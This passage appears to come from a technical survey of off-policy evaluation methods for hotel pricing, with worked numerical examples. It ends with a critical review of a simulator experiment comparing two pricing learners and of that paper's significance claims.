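The last term is the model's weighted error on the price the hotel charged. Suppose the chain uses the fixed-competitor simulator as r̂. The average corrections are then −7.4 for "always 100" and +8.7 for "always 120", which cancel the simulator's errors in the matching market and put the policies in the right order.

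| Method | "Always 100" | "Always 120" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 50 (3.1) | 54 (0.6) | 4 (3.3) |
| Self-normalized | 50 (2.2) | 54 (0.6) | 4 (2.3) |
| Direct method, fixed-competitor simulator | 57.4 | 45.3 | −12.1 |
| Doubly robust, same simulator | 50 (2.3) | 54 (0.6) | 4 (2.3) |

The table shows each method's average estimate, with standard errors in brackets. The direct method has no standard error because the simulator's parameters are fixed here, which makes it look more precise than it is. Combining the wrong simulator with importance weights still improves on plain importance sampling, because the weights then multiply the simulator's prediction errors, which are smaller on average than whole revenues.

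The name "doubly robust" comes from the estimator's bias. If the analyst uses logging probabilities π̂₀ when the true ones are π₀, the bias is

E[Σₐ π(a | x) · (r̂(x, a) − r(x, a)) · (1 − π₀(a | x)/π̂₀(a | x))].

This is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are correct. Suppose the chain meant to charge 100 on 5% of days, but a software fault made it 4%. Importance sampling then underestimates "always 100" by 10, while the doubly robust estimate is too high by only 7.4 × 0.2, or about 1.5. The formula treats r̂ as fixed in advance, so analysts fit the model on one part of the log and evaluate the policy on another.

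The reward model helps less when fewer customers buy. In *Loss Functions for Discrete Contextual Pricing with Observational Data* (Biggs, Gao and Sun, 2021), importance sampling performs well when purchases are rare. This is consistent with the toy example, where a perfect reward model removes about half of the variance for "always 100" when half of customers buy, but only about 2% when 2% buy.

### What has to be true, and what the analyst can check

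Support requires π₀(a | x) > 0 wherever π(a | x) > 0. If this fails, importance sampling in effect counts the reward from the unsupported actions as zero. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) prove that the resulting bias is minus the expected reward the target policy would earn from those actions.

Suppose the target policy charges 110 on half of days and 120 on the rest, and the log has no days at 110. Importance sampling then returns 27. Self-normalizing returns 54, which is the value of always charging 120, and the error is harder to notice because 54 is plausible. The average weight reveals the problem, since it should be close to 1 and is about 0.5 here. Even when the log includes every price the target policy uses, very small logging probabilities make estimates unreliable, so the analyst should also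 check how few records account for most of the total weight.

There is no hidden confounding if, among customers with the same recorded x, the price was unrelated to what they would have done at each price. The log cannot confirm this, so the best evidence is knowledge of how the hotel set its prices. If the hotel drew prices at random with known probabilities, the condition holds by design. Otherwise, as Biggs and colleagues note, it holds if the pricing decisions depended only on information the hotel recorded.

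A demand model can leave out some of the factors that influenced the old prices. Kallus and Zhou (2021), in *Stateful Offline Contextual Policy Evaluation and Learning*, observe that inventory often affects the price without otherwise affecting the customer's response. If a hotel charges more when few rooms are left, and guests don't know how many are left, the analyst can estimate guests' responses without adjusting for the number of rooms. This would no longer hold if the website told guests that only two rooms were left, or if a festival missing from the log both filled the hotel and made later guests willing to pay more.

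An analyst can get around hidden confounding by, for example, using only the price changes that a cost shock caused. But this requires the shock to affect demand only through the price, which the analyst cannot fully verify from the log either.

The market must also stay the same during the log and after it ends. When records come from several logging policies, *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (2026) assumes that the mix of customers and their responses are the same under each policy. If a hotel charged 100 in winter and 120 in summer, an analyst who simply pooled the two seasons would mistake summer demand for an effect of the higher price. The analyst can look for changes within the log by comparing early and late bookings at the same price. Allowing for a change after the log ends requires additional methods and assumptions.

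### Why the chain randomized by market-day

Suppose the chain had instead drawn a separate price for each customer, with many customers in each town every day. Nearly all of them would see 120, so a competitor that follows the hotel's usual price would charge everyone 120. The few customers offered 100 would compare it with the competitor's 120. Their log-odds of buying would be 1 − 4 + 3.6 = 0.6, and the hotel would earn 64.6 on average from each of them, compared with 54.0 from each of the others.

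In the logged data, "always 100" would appear better by more than 10 per customer. With 10,000 customers, the standard error would be 3.7, so the result would look convincing. But once the hotel charged everyone 100, the competitor would follow and revenue would fall to 50.0.

The customer-level experiment fails despite full support and perfect randomization, because the competitor reacts to the prices offered to other customers, and that reaction affects each customer's response. Rawat lists the absence of such interference among the conditions for OPE. When the chain randomizes by market-day, the competitor faces a single price all day, so the day's data include its reaction to that price.

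This works only if the competitor reacts within the day. If it takes a day to respond, most days priced at 100 follow a day priced at 120, and the log has nearly the same error as before. The chain would then have to randomize whole weeks or longer, which would leave fewer independent records. A competitor may also ignore an occasional low-price day but match a permanent cut, and the chain could not learn this from a log of occasional low-price days.

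### Sequences of decisions

The market-days in the worked log were independent. When today's price affects tomorrow's rooms or tomorrow's competitor, the weight has to cover the whole sequence of decisions up to that point:

ρₜ = w₀ · w₁ · … · wₜ.

Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward by the weight accumulated so far, ρₜ, and averages Σₜ γᵗρₜrₜ over the logged sequences. An older form multiplies the total discounted reward by the final weight, which adds noise to early rewards for no benefit.

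These products of probability ratios become very large. Suppose the target policy always chooses one price, and the logging policy chose that price with probability one half at every step. The probability that a logged sequence matches the target policy for 14 steps is 1/2¹⁴, or one in 16,384. A matching sequence then has a weight of 16,384 for the final reward, and every other sequence has a weight of zero. A log of 10,000 sequences has a 54% chance of containing no match.

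In this setting, the variance of the weight after T steps is 2ᵀ − 1. Rawat computes it for an engine-replacement problem with the same logging probability, and it rises from 3 at two steps to 1,023 at ten. Self-normalizing does not solve this, because the formula divides by zero when no logged sequence matches the new policy, as happened in 21 of Rawat's 40 ten-step logs.

The reported standard error can be misleadingly small. In another of Rawat's examples, the true variance of the weights is 5.8 billion at 64 steps, far higher than at 32. An estimate from 100,000 simulated sequences was lower at 64 steps than at 32 because the sample did not include the rare sequences responsible for most of the variance. An analyst with a long-horizon log should therefore also check the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In Rawat's simulation of targeted promotions, a log of 500 sequences from a uniformly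 random policy had an effective size of less than 3 for every candidate except the uniform policy.

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids multiplying weights. It learns Q̂ₜ(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s at step t and following the target policy afterward. The analyst works backward from the last decision, starting with Q̂_T = 0, and at each step fits the regression

Q̂ₜ(s, a) ≈ E[rₜ + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | sₜ₊₁) Q̂ₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, a′) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a].

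The estimated policy value is the average of Σₐ π(a | s₀)Q̂₀(s₀, a) over the logged starting states.

Consider a hotel with one room left and two customers still to come, ignoring discounting. In the matching market, "always 120" earns 54.0 on average from a customer who arrives while the room is free. The room is still free after the first customer 55% of the time, so the expected total is 54.0 + 0.55 × 54.0 = 83.7. The same calculation gives 75.0 for "always 100". FQE's regressions can use every customer who was quoted the relevant price, regardless of what the hotel quoted the other customer, so FQE doesn't need a logged sequence that matches the new policy from start to finish.

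FQE requires the recorded state to contain everything from the past that affects the future. If the competitor retaliates after two consecutive days of low prices and the state omits yesterday's price, FQE averages over days with and without retaliation. Errors in the regressions for later steps also carry over into those for earlier steps. To measure the uncertainty, Rawat describes resampling whole sequences, because steps within a sequence are not independent, and refitting every regression each time.

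The doubly robust correction also extends to sequences. In Rawat's ten-step engine example, its root mean squared error was 0.36, compared with 4.96 for importance sampling. It still multiplies the value model's errors by products of weights, so it relies on the model being accurate enough to keep those errors small.

Pricing problems often have a more specific structure that makes evaluation easier. Kallus and Zhou note that a sale removes one room from inventory and a refusal removes none, so only the customer's response is unknown. If that response depends on the price and the customer but not on the inventory, the analyst can estimate it by pooling customers across all dates and stock levels, then calculate the changes in inventory. In the two-customer example, the same estimate of the probability of buying at 120 applies to both customers. Each weight then covers only one decision, however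 long the season is. This would fail if a competitor reacted to past prices, because customers' responses would then depend on those prices too.

### When the old prices hardly varied

Many hotels have never randomized a price. Elmachtoub, Gupta and Zhao (2023), in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing*, point out that if a firm sets prices by a fixed rule, a new policy that raises them all by 2% has no overlap with the log. The importance weights are then undefined, although most managers would feel able to predict the effect of such a small change.

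What justifies the managers' confidence is that revenue probably changes smoothly with price. Elmachtoub and colleagues build this into the estimator. They keep the doubly robust form but choose the weights directly, to minimize

max over plausible revenue functions r of the mean squared error of V̂.

A revenue function is plausible if expected revenue lies between zero and the price charged and if its difference from a reference model is smooth enough. The weights are chosen so that any plausible function has nearly the same average over the weighted logged customers and prices as over the target ones. When the logged and target data overlap enough, the error shrinks at about the same rate as with doubly robust estimation.

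They tested the method on loan offers from a North American auto lender, treating the interest rate as the price. A separate model, fitted to more of the data, served as the ground truth. For a 5% rate increase in one group of loans, the method had a mean squared error of 0.11, compared with 0.17 for regression alone and 0.80 for a doubly robust method that assumed linear demand. For a 5% rate cut in another group, the linear doubly robust method did better, with an error of 0.58 compared with 0.69 for their method.

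A variant of the method gives a lower confidence bound on revenue, which is safer but may be too loose to use. With samples of 50 loans, the 90% bound for a 5% increase averaged 1.99 in the first group, where the true value was 4.22, and 0.45 in the second, where the true value was 2.77. The bound also depends on how smooth the analyst assumes the revenue function is, and a log with almost no price variation provides little evidence about its smoothness.

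Bian, Wang and Qi (2024), in *A Tale of Two Cities*, assume only that demand does not rise when the price does. Demand at a price the firm never charged must therefore lie between demand at the nearest lower and higher prices in the log. In the worked log, 50% of customers bought at 100 and 45% at 120, so between 45% and 50% would buy at 110. Revenue at 110 is then between 49.5 and 55.0 per customer, before allowing for sampling error. This range includes the 54.0 that the hotel earns at 120, so the hotel can't tell from the log whether 110 or 120 would earn more. Above 120, the log gives only an upper limit on demand, because it contains no higher price to set a lower limit.

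An owner who has only ranges needs a rule for choosing. Suppose the log had prices of 120 and 160, with 160 earning 56.7, and the owner is considering 150, for which the bounds are 53.2 and 67.5. Under Bian and colleagues' pessimistic rule, the owner chooses the price with the best worst case, which is 160. Under their opportunistic rule, the owner minimizes the largest possible regret. Choosing 150 could give up at most 3.5, while staying at 160 could give up 10.8, so the owner chooses 150. Both choices are reasonable, and the logged data can't determine which attitude to risk the owner should have.

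These bounds still require unconfounded estimates of demand at the logged prices. Hotels often charge more on busy nights, so their raw data may show demand rising with price, and assuming monotonicity doesn't remove this confounding.

Tanaka and colleagues have an estimator for rankings, such as a booking site's list of hotels, that works with fully deterministic logs. It relies on users clicking different items even when the site always shows the same list. The estimator weights each item's reward by the probability of a click under the new ranking divided by the probability under the old one. This is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new ranking could also have been clicked under the old one, and if the expected reward after a click does not depend on the other items shown. The site must also estimate the ratios of click probabilities well. The condition that other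 items don't affect the reward is doubtful for hotels, since guests compare prices before booking. A hotel evaluating its own price also has no equivalent source of variation, because customers who all saw a price of 120 provide no direct evidence about a price of 100.

If the old policy did randomize a little, the owner can ask a more modest question. Lai and Wager (2026), in *Estimating Dynamic Marginal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness*, estimate the effect of a very small change to the incumbent policy. Suppose the change replaces a price of 120 with 100 on a small fraction ε of occasions. The new policy's probabilities are π₀(1 + εH), where H is the relative change in the probability of each price. The weight for a sequence is

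(1 + εH₀)(1 + εH₁)… = 1 + ε(H₀ + H₁ + …) + terms in ε² and higher.

For small ε, the product becomes a sum. The rate at which value changes with ε is therefore

E[Σₜ γᵗHₜGₜ],

where Gₜ is the discounted reward from step t onward. Earlier rewards drop out because a change at step t cannot affect them. If the logging policy chose between 100 and 120 with equal probability, H is 1 at a price of 100 and −1 at 120. Over 14 steps, the sum of H lies between −14 and 14, and every logged sequence contributes something. Evaluating "always 100" on the same log would mean relying on the one sequence in 16,384 with a weight of 16,384.

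Unlike FQE, Lai and Wager's method does not need the recorded state to capture everything that matters, but it does need prices to be unconfounded given the recorded history. It also cannot evaluate a switch to prices the old policy never charged. In one of their simulations, customers judge today's price against past ones, a common reason for a discount to have lasting effects.

The estimate is a slope at the current policy, so an owner can use it to decide whether to lower prices slightly. Extrapolating it to a full switch is risky. In the example with one room and two customers, extrapolating from the slope at "always 120" gives a loss of 8.9 for switching entirely to 100, close to the true loss of 8.7. The extrapolation would be much less accurate if the competitor ignored an occasional cheap day but matched a week of them.

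## Estimating performance in a changed market from logs

The estimators in the previous section measure how a policy would perform in the market that produced the log. A hotel that plans to launch a policy next winter, or in another city, needs to know how it would perform in a market that may be different. Several methods can assess this from the same log without a simulator, but each needs an extra assumption about what can change or by how much.

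### The worst market within a given distance

Distributionally robust OPE estimates the lowest value a policy could have in any market close enough to the logged one. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* for cases such as a firm taking its pricing policy into a new market. Their method allows for covariate shift, in which the mix of customers changes, and concept drift, in which customers with the same recorded features respond differently.

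They measure the distance between markets with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P₀ is the distribution of customers and their responses in the logged market, and P is the distribution in a new one, the divergence is

D(P ‖ P₀) = E_P[ln(P/P₀)],

which is zero if the two are identical. The robust value of a policy at radius δ is

R_δ(π) = min over all P with D(P ‖ P₀) ≤ δ of E_P[R],

where R is the revenue the policy earns from one customer.

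In the worked market with a matching competitor, the share of customers who buy at 100 is 0.50. If that share fell to 0.40, the divergence would be 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.020. With this divergence as the radius, the worst case for "always 100" is 40.0. At the same radius, the probability of buying at 120 can fall from 0.45 to 0.35, so the worst case for "always 120" is 42.2. Both values drop by about a fifth, and the higher price still looks better.

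With many kinds of customers, the minimum runs over infinitely many distributions, but a standard result (the dual formula) reduces it to a search over one number:

R_δ(π) = max over α > 0 of { −α ln E[e^(−R/α)] − αδ }.

The expectation is over the logged market, so an analyst can estimate it by applying importance weights to e^(−R/α) instead of R. For "always 100", the best α is about 247, and the formula gives 45.0 − 5.0 = 40.0. The outcome probabilities in the worst market are the logged probabilities multiplied by e^(−R/α) and rescaled to sum to 1. That factor is 2/3 for a sale and 1 for no sale, which lowers the odds of buying from 1 to 2/3 and the probability from 0.50 to 0.40.

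A policy that can charge any price creates another difficulty. If it would charge 113.40, the log may not contain a single record at that price. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing*, use a kernel K, a function that counts nearby prices but gives less weight to those further away. The weight on a record with price p becomes

K((p − π(x))/h) / (h · π₀(p | x)),

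where π(x) is the price the new policy would have charged and h is the bandwidth, which determines how near a price must be. A wider bandwidth uses more records but mixes in responses to less similar prices.

Xu and colleagues then add a doubly robust correction that models e^(−R/α) instead of revenue. Because this quantity depends on α, searching over α would normally require a new regression for every value tried. They avoid this by first estimating α roughly and fitting the regressions only at that value. The method needs two outcome models and a model of the logging policy. As with ordinary doubly robust estimation, moderate errors in these models have little effect on the estimate. In simulations, the method outperformed weighting alone on large logs but could be less stable with fewer than 1,000 records.

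The evidence from real hotel data is weaker. Xu and colleagues trained pricing policies on Expedia searches and scored them in a simulated worst case. Their robust policy scored 6.35 and an ordinary one 6.20, a difference well within the standard errors of 0.6 and 0.7. The scores also came from a regression fitted to the training data, not from bookings at the new prices. The method still requires support and no hidden confounding, because the radius accounts for changes after the log ends, not for bias in the estimate of the logged market.

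### What a radius means in the market

A hotelier needs a radius of 0.020 translated into a change in demand to judge whether it is plausible. For "always 100", that radius has the same effect as cutting the demand intercept from 1.0 to about 0.6. Xu and colleagues tested radii from 0.1 to 0.3 in their simulations. In the toy market, a radius of 0.2 would be equivalent to cutting the intercept to −0.4, after which fewer than one customer in five would buy at 100.

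The meaning of a given radius also depends on the share of visitors who buy. On a website where 2% of visitors book, a radius just over 0.020 includes a market in which nobody books, so every policy's worst case is zero. Xu and colleagues rule this out by requiring the radius to be smaller than −ln(probability of no purchase). An owner therefore can't reuse a radius from one market in another.

Blanchet and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the radius. If the owner has data from several past environments, they can use the differences between them to estimate how large a shift to expect. Blanchet and colleagues propose this for a data set on voters in 101 Michigan cities, and a hotel chain could do the same with towns or years. If the share buying at 100 fell from 0.50 one year to 0.45 the next, the divergence would be 0.005. A fall to 0.40 would give about four times that, because the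 divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. Alternatively, the owner can treat robustness as insurance, decide how much expected revenue to give up for it, and use the largest radius that keeps the loss within that amount.

An owner who knows something about the target markets can choose a better size for the ambiguity set. *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)* (2020) suggests the size whose policy performs best in the least favorable of several known populations. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the size from a separate calibration sample, and the required size shrinks as that sample grows. The second method is most useful to a firm that already has some data from the new market.

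The KL radius also penalizes policies with variable revenue. For a small radius δ, the worst case is roughly the average revenue minus √(2δ) times the standard deviation of revenue. Revenue per customer has a standard deviation of 60 at a price of 120 and 50 at a price of 100, so the worst case for "always 120" falls faster as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.2, "always 100" has the better worst case, 19.5 compared with 18.4. The ranking changes because of how KL measures distance, since the log contains no evidence that demand is more likely to collapse at 120.

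### Naming the shift instead

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) avoids the translation problem by defining the possible markets through named parameters. It argues that sets based on statistical distance can be too conservative. In one of its medical examples, the worst case over subpopulations is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

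Their method is for predictive models, but its main formula also works for sales. Suppose a customer's log-odds of buying are η, and the analyst wants to shift them by s. Each logged record then gets the extra weight

e^(sY) · (1 + e^η)/(1 + e^(η+s)),

where Y is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. For an intercept cut of 0.405 at a price of 100, this is 0.8 for sales and 1.2 for refusals. The estimate for "always 100" falls from 50.0 to 40.0, and the same cut gives 42.4 for "always 120". An analyst can therefore do part of a simulator sweep on the log itself. Letting s vary with the competitor's recorded price does the same for competitor sensitivity.

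The analyst still has to estimate η, and large shifts produce large weights and noisy estimates. Thams and colleagues use an approximation to find the worst small shift without weighting.

Varying a named parameter has the opposite weakness to using a KL radius, because it misses shifts that nobody thought of. If only the intercept changes, "always 120" stays ahead until the intercept falls below about −1.2. Using a KL radius shows that a much smaller shift can put it behind, but only if the owner looks for the worst-case difference between the policies instead of comparing each policy's own worst case.

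We can calculate that difference if we assume that anyone who would buy at 120 would also buy at 100. In the logged market, 45% of customers would then buy at either price, 5% only at 100 and 50% at neither. Raising the price from 100 to 120 gains 20 from each customer who would buy at either price and loses 100 from each who would buy only at 100. The net gain disappears if those shares become 41.2% and 8.2%, which requires a radius of only 0.011. A radius of 0.020, at which the separate worst cases favored "always 120", includes a market where "always 120" earns 47.9 and "always 100" earns 49.5.

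In market terms, the policies tie when b − c, the customers' sensitivity to a price rise that the competitor matches, rises from 0.010 to about 0.017 and the intercept rises to about 1.6. The two approaches work well together because the KL search finds a dangerous shift and the choice model expresses it in terms that a hotelier can check against evidence.

### When only the mix of customers changes

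Covariate-shift methods assume that the mix of customers changes but customers with the same recorded features respond to each price as before. *Offline Dynamic Pricing under Covariate Shift and Local Differential Privacy* makes this assumption to price new products using sales data from other markets. Its method predicts revenue pessimistically and chooses the price with the highest prediction.

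Suppose 40% of the customers in the worked market are business travelers and 60% are on holiday, with these purchase probabilities:

| | Buys at 100 | Buys at 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Holiday | 0.30 | 0.23 |

These give the same averages as before, 50.0 and 54.0. Suppose the hotel opens in a resort where 90% of customers are on holiday. The analyst multiplies each record's weight by the ratio of that customer type's share in the new market to its share in the log. This ratio is 0.25 for business travelers and 1.5 for holidaymakers. "Always 100" then earns 35.0 and "always 120" earns 34.2, so the lower price is better.

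As Shimizu and colleagues explain, the usual version of this method needs a sample of customers from the new market, and every type of customer there must also appear in the log. If the new mix of customers is unknown, the owner can use the worst case over possible mixes. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, does this with doubly robust estimates of how each person responds, letting only the distribution of people's characteristics vary. In experiments based on a Californian welfare-to-work program, robust policies did better than ordinary ones when trained and tested on different counties.

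If only the customer mix changes and responses stay fixed, "always 120" in the example loses its lead when holidaymakers exceed 85% of customers, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.149. When responses could change too, a radius of only 0.011 was enough. But if holidaymakers in the resort can easily rent an apartment instead, they will respond differently from those in the log, and reweighting the mix won't correct for that.

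### Forecasting from the calendar

A hotel estimating a policy's performance next winter can't treat the date as another customer feature, because the log has no records from next winter to reweight. Methods for future periods therefore assume that some past pattern will repeat or continue.

An earlier approach, which Shimizu and colleagues use as a baseline, estimates the new policy's value separately in each past period and then extrapolates with a regression on the period number. Short periods leave few records for each estimate, and the accuracy of the extrapolation depends on whether the fitted trend continues.

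Shimizu and colleagues use a time feature φ(t) instead, such as the month or the day of the week. For a future date t′, they estimate the policy's value as the average over logged records of

[1{φ(tᵢ) = φ(t′)}/P(φ(t′))] · wᵢ · (Rᵢ − f̂(xᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ)) + Σₐ π(a | xᵢ, t′) f̂(xᵢ, t′, a).

The new factor discards records from other seasons and scales up the rest. The regression f̂ is meant to account for differences between dates in the same season.

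For example, suppose the demand intercept is 1.0 in summer and 0.5 in winter, and the log covers both seasons equally. An ordinary OPE estimate for the policy "always 120" averages over both seasons and gives 46.9. An estimate from only the winter records gives 39.8, which is the right forecast for next winter if it resembles past winters.

A finer time feature makes the matched dates more similar but leaves fewer records in each group. Matching on month and day of the week splits the chain's 10,000 records into 84 groups of about 119, each with only six records at a price of 100. Shimizu and colleagues choose the feature by estimating this trade-off from the data, measuring bias relative to the finest feature available.

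They prove that, with support, the remaining bias is the average of

[q(x, t, a) − q(x, t′, a)] − [f̂(x, t, a) − f̂(x, t′, a)]

over logged dates that share the future date's time feature, where q is the true expected reward. In other words, it is the part of the change between past and future winters that the regression fails to predict. Suppose an airline drops its route to the town and next winter's intercept falls to 0. "Always 120" will then earn 27.8, but the estimate stays at 39.8, because no past winter contains such a change. More data from past winters would only make the wrong forecast more precise.

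In the simulated test, the method's estimates followed the policy's value through eight seasons, while the trend regression was sometimes far off. But the simulation repeated the first year's seasons in the second, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when the seasonal pattern changes. When the season explained little of the reward, the method did about as well as ordinary OPE. On logs from a video app, policies trained with the method averaged 1.67 on a measure of viewing time, compared with 1.48 for the best alternative. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.63 and 0.31, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

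A hotel with several years of records can test its forecasting method on last winter. It can use only earlier winters to forecast last winter's revenue under the policy it was using then, and compare the forecast with what it earned. If that forecast is poor, a forecast for a new policy probably will be too.

### Allowing for hidden confounding

The methods above assume that the log is an unbiased record of the old market. Sensitivity analysis relaxes this assumption by calculating how much an unrecorded factor could have distorted the estimate. Mandal describes one version, which Kallus and Zhou proposed in 2018, as a worst case over the logging probabilities.

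The analyst chooses a parameter Γ ≥ 1 and assumes that the true probability of the logged price, given everything the price-setter knew, was within a factor of Γ of the estimated probability. *Towards Robust Off-Policy Learning for Runtime Uncertainty* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses a limit of this form, written e^α, for failures in carrying out a policy, such as a backup rule taking over at busy times. The same arithmetic gives bounds for hidden confounding.

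Suppose a revenue manager, rather than a random draw, set the prices in the worked log and charged 100 on 5% of days. With Γ = 1.2, the true probability of charging 100 on a given day could be anywhere from 4.2% to 6%. The lowest value for "always 100" assumes that the manager was most likely to charge 100 on exactly the days when the customer bought. Sales then get weights 1.2 times too large, and refusals weights 1.2 times too small. Correcting both divides the odds of buying by 1.2², or 1.44. The opposite assumption multiplies the odds by 1.44 and gives the highest value. With self-normalized weights, "always 100" is therefore worth between 41.0 and 59.0.

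The interval for "always 120" is much narrower, from 53.4 to 54.6, because almost every customer saw that price. If the probability of charging 100 was between 4.2% and 6%, the probability of charging 120 was between 94% and 95.8%, so a hidden factor could hardly change the weights. Sensitivity bounds therefore tend to be narrow for a policy close to the incumbent and wide for one that mostly uses rare prices. Neither interval includes sampling error.

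The owner can't estimate Γ from the log, because it describes the influence of factors the log doesn't record. The owner can instead choose a plausible value by looking at the effect of recorded factors. If the manager charged 100 on 4% of weekdays and 8% of weekends, the weekend doubled the probability of that price, and an unrecorded concert might do the same. The owner can also calculate the Γ at which the decision would change. Here "always 100" could be the better policy once Γ exceeds about 1.08. Few people who know how revenue managers work would rule out an influence that small, so the owner should not conclude from this log that 120 is better.

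### Markets the log does not contain

An analyst can use these methods for some of what a simulator does, such as shifting demand, changing the customer mix or forecasting a season, while still using real customers' responses. But reweighting only changes how often logged events occur. By definition, the KL method excludes any market where an event has positive probability but had zero probability in the logged market.

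That matters when competitors change their behavior. In the worked log the competitor always matches, so no record shows the hotel at 100 and the competitor at 110. The radius must be about 0.136 to include a market with the same purchase probabilities as one where the competitor holds at 110. At that radius, the worst case for "always 100" is 24.6, although the policy would earn 57.4 if the competitor held its price. The owner gets a very low lower bound and no indication that competitor behavior should be investigated.

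Estimating demand at prices missing from the log also requires extra assumptions. Bian and colleagues bound demand at these prices by assuming that a higher price never increases it, and they also assume that demand depends only on the current price. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how the competitor reacts as well as on customers' tastes. If the hotel raised its price from 100 to 120 and the competitor responded by raising its own from 100 to 130, the log-odds of buying would change by −0.8 + 0.9 = +0.1, so demand would rise and the bounds could be wrong.

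A simulator can estimate performance when a competitor stops matching prices, but only if the analyst assumes how sensitive demand is to the competitor's price. The analyst can't estimate that sensitivity from this log because the two prices always move together.

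## An experiment that shifted demand and competition in a hotel simulator

Shen and Jaillet used two algorithms to learn policies in a hotel simulator, which they had fitted to 61,619 bookings from a hotel chain. They then tested the policies with a parameter sweep like the one in the toy market. They mainly wanted to know whether a pricing algorithm learns better if a choice model fills in results that have not arrived yet.

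A hotel may not know right away what a price earned, because guests cancel or change bookings up to 14 days after making them. These changes account for 20–40% of revenue. One of the two algorithms, the waiting learner, learns from a booking only once its outcome is known. The other, the model-assisted learner, draws a likely outcome from the choice model and learns from it at once. Both are deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each price and choose the price with the highest estimate.

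The choice model is a multinomial logit with 47 parameters. Its inputs include 12 customer features and competitors' prices. On validation data, its predictions of the total reward were off by $2.30 on average, less than 2% of the mean revenue from a booking. The error was about 12% for the delayed part of the reward alone.

The hotel has 26 rooms, so there are 27 possible inventory levels, and the learner chooses among 13 prices from $450 to $800. It sees only how many rooms are left, so a finished policy is a list of 27 prices, one for each inventory level. It cannot respond directly to weak demand or a cheap competitor.

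This set-up favors the model-assisted learner, as Shen and Jaillet acknowledge, because the simulated customers follow the same family of choice model that the learner uses to fill in outcomes. No model would fit real guests that well. Even so, the model-assisted learner had no clear advantage in the unshifted market. Across seven amounts of training, with 20 random seeds (independent training runs) per learner, its revenue ranged from 4.2% lower to 3.4% higher than the waiting learner's, and no difference was statistically significant.

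### Results in the shifted markets

For the sweep, Shen and Jaillet trained both learners at the fitted parameters, then tested them with one parameter multiplied by a factor. They used 54 seeds per learner. The table gives average revenue and the p-values that the paper marks with stars, which are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Parameter | Factor | Waiting | Model-assisted | Difference | Relative difference | Uncorrected p |
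|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand intercept | 0.5 | −$1,803 | −$1,598 | +$205 | +11.4% | < 0.001 |
| Demand intercept | 0.85 | $6,029 | $6,780 | +$751 | +12.4% | < 0.001 |
| Demand intercept | 1 | $11,502 | $11,387 | −$115 | −1.0% | no star |
| Demand intercept | 1.15 | $13,415 | $12,894 | −$521 | −3.9% | < 0.05 |
| Demand intercept | 1.5 | $24,649 | $26,547 | +$1,898 | +7.7% | < 0.01 |
| Competitor sensitivity | 0.7 | $12,189 | $13,457 | +$1,268 | +10.4% | < 0.001 |
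| Competitor sensitivity | 0.85 | $11,234 | $11,892 | +$658 | +5.9% | < 0.05 |
| Competitor sensitivity | 1 | $11,502 | $11,387 | −$115 | −1.0% | no star |
| Competitor sensitivity | 1.15 | $10,917 | $9,866 | −$1,051 | −9.6% | < 0.05 |
| Competitor sensitivity | 1.3 | $9,906 | $9,719 | −$187 | −1.9% | no star |

The two rows with a factor of 1 are the same unshifted market, so the paper's "10 scenarios" are eight shifts and one baseline.

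At half the demand intercept, both learners lose money, and the 11.4% gain means that the model-assisted learner loses $205 less than the waiting learner. The paper divides each difference by the size of the waiting learner's revenue, so a small dollar difference becomes a large percentage when that revenue is close to zero. The 7.7% gain at the highest intercept is nine times as large in dollars.

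The results don't change steadily with the size of the shift either. As the intercept rises, the model-assisted learner is first ahead, then behind, then ahead again. As competitor sensitivity rises from 1 to 1.3, its shortfall grows from 1.0% to 9.6%, then shrinks to 1.9%. An owner who expects demand to be 30% stronger can't tell from the rows for 15% and 50% which learner would do better. Shen and Jaillet leave the cause of the losses to future work.

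The choice of learner affects revenue less than the shift does. Cutting the intercept by 15% reduces the waiting learner's revenue by $5,473, or 48%, and switching learners recovers only $751 of the loss. Raising the intercept by 15% increases revenue by just 17%, so a forecast that assumed equal effects in both directions would badly underestimate the risk.

Higher competitor sensitivity mostly lowers revenue in the hotel simulator, whereas it raised revenue in the toy market. The parameter has a different meaning in the hotel simulator, which uses the ratio of the hotel's price to its competitors' prices instead of the competitor's price alone.

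Shen and Jaillet explain the gains by extrapolation, which doesn't fit the experiment very well. They argue that a logit model's predictions change smoothly with its inputs, so its errors should be limited in unfamiliar conditions, while a neural network has no such guarantee. But the learner uses the choice model only during training, and by the stated design, training ends before the market shifts. After that, only the list of 27 prices matters. There is some doubt about the design, though, because the paper lists 1,080 training runs for this experiment, when 108 trained policies would have been enough to fill every row.

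### Checking the significance claims

Ten comparisons at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive if they are independent and no real differences exist. Shen and Jaillet therefore use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first one that is not below its threshold.

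The paper's abstract and main text report that five gains survive the correction. The fifth, a gain of 5.9%, would need a p-value of at most 0.05/6, or about 0.008, but its single star means its p-value is above 0.01, so it fails. A figure caption in the appendix lists four significant gains. The losses of 3.9% and 9.6% have one star each and also fail, although the text describes them as significant alongside the corrected gains.

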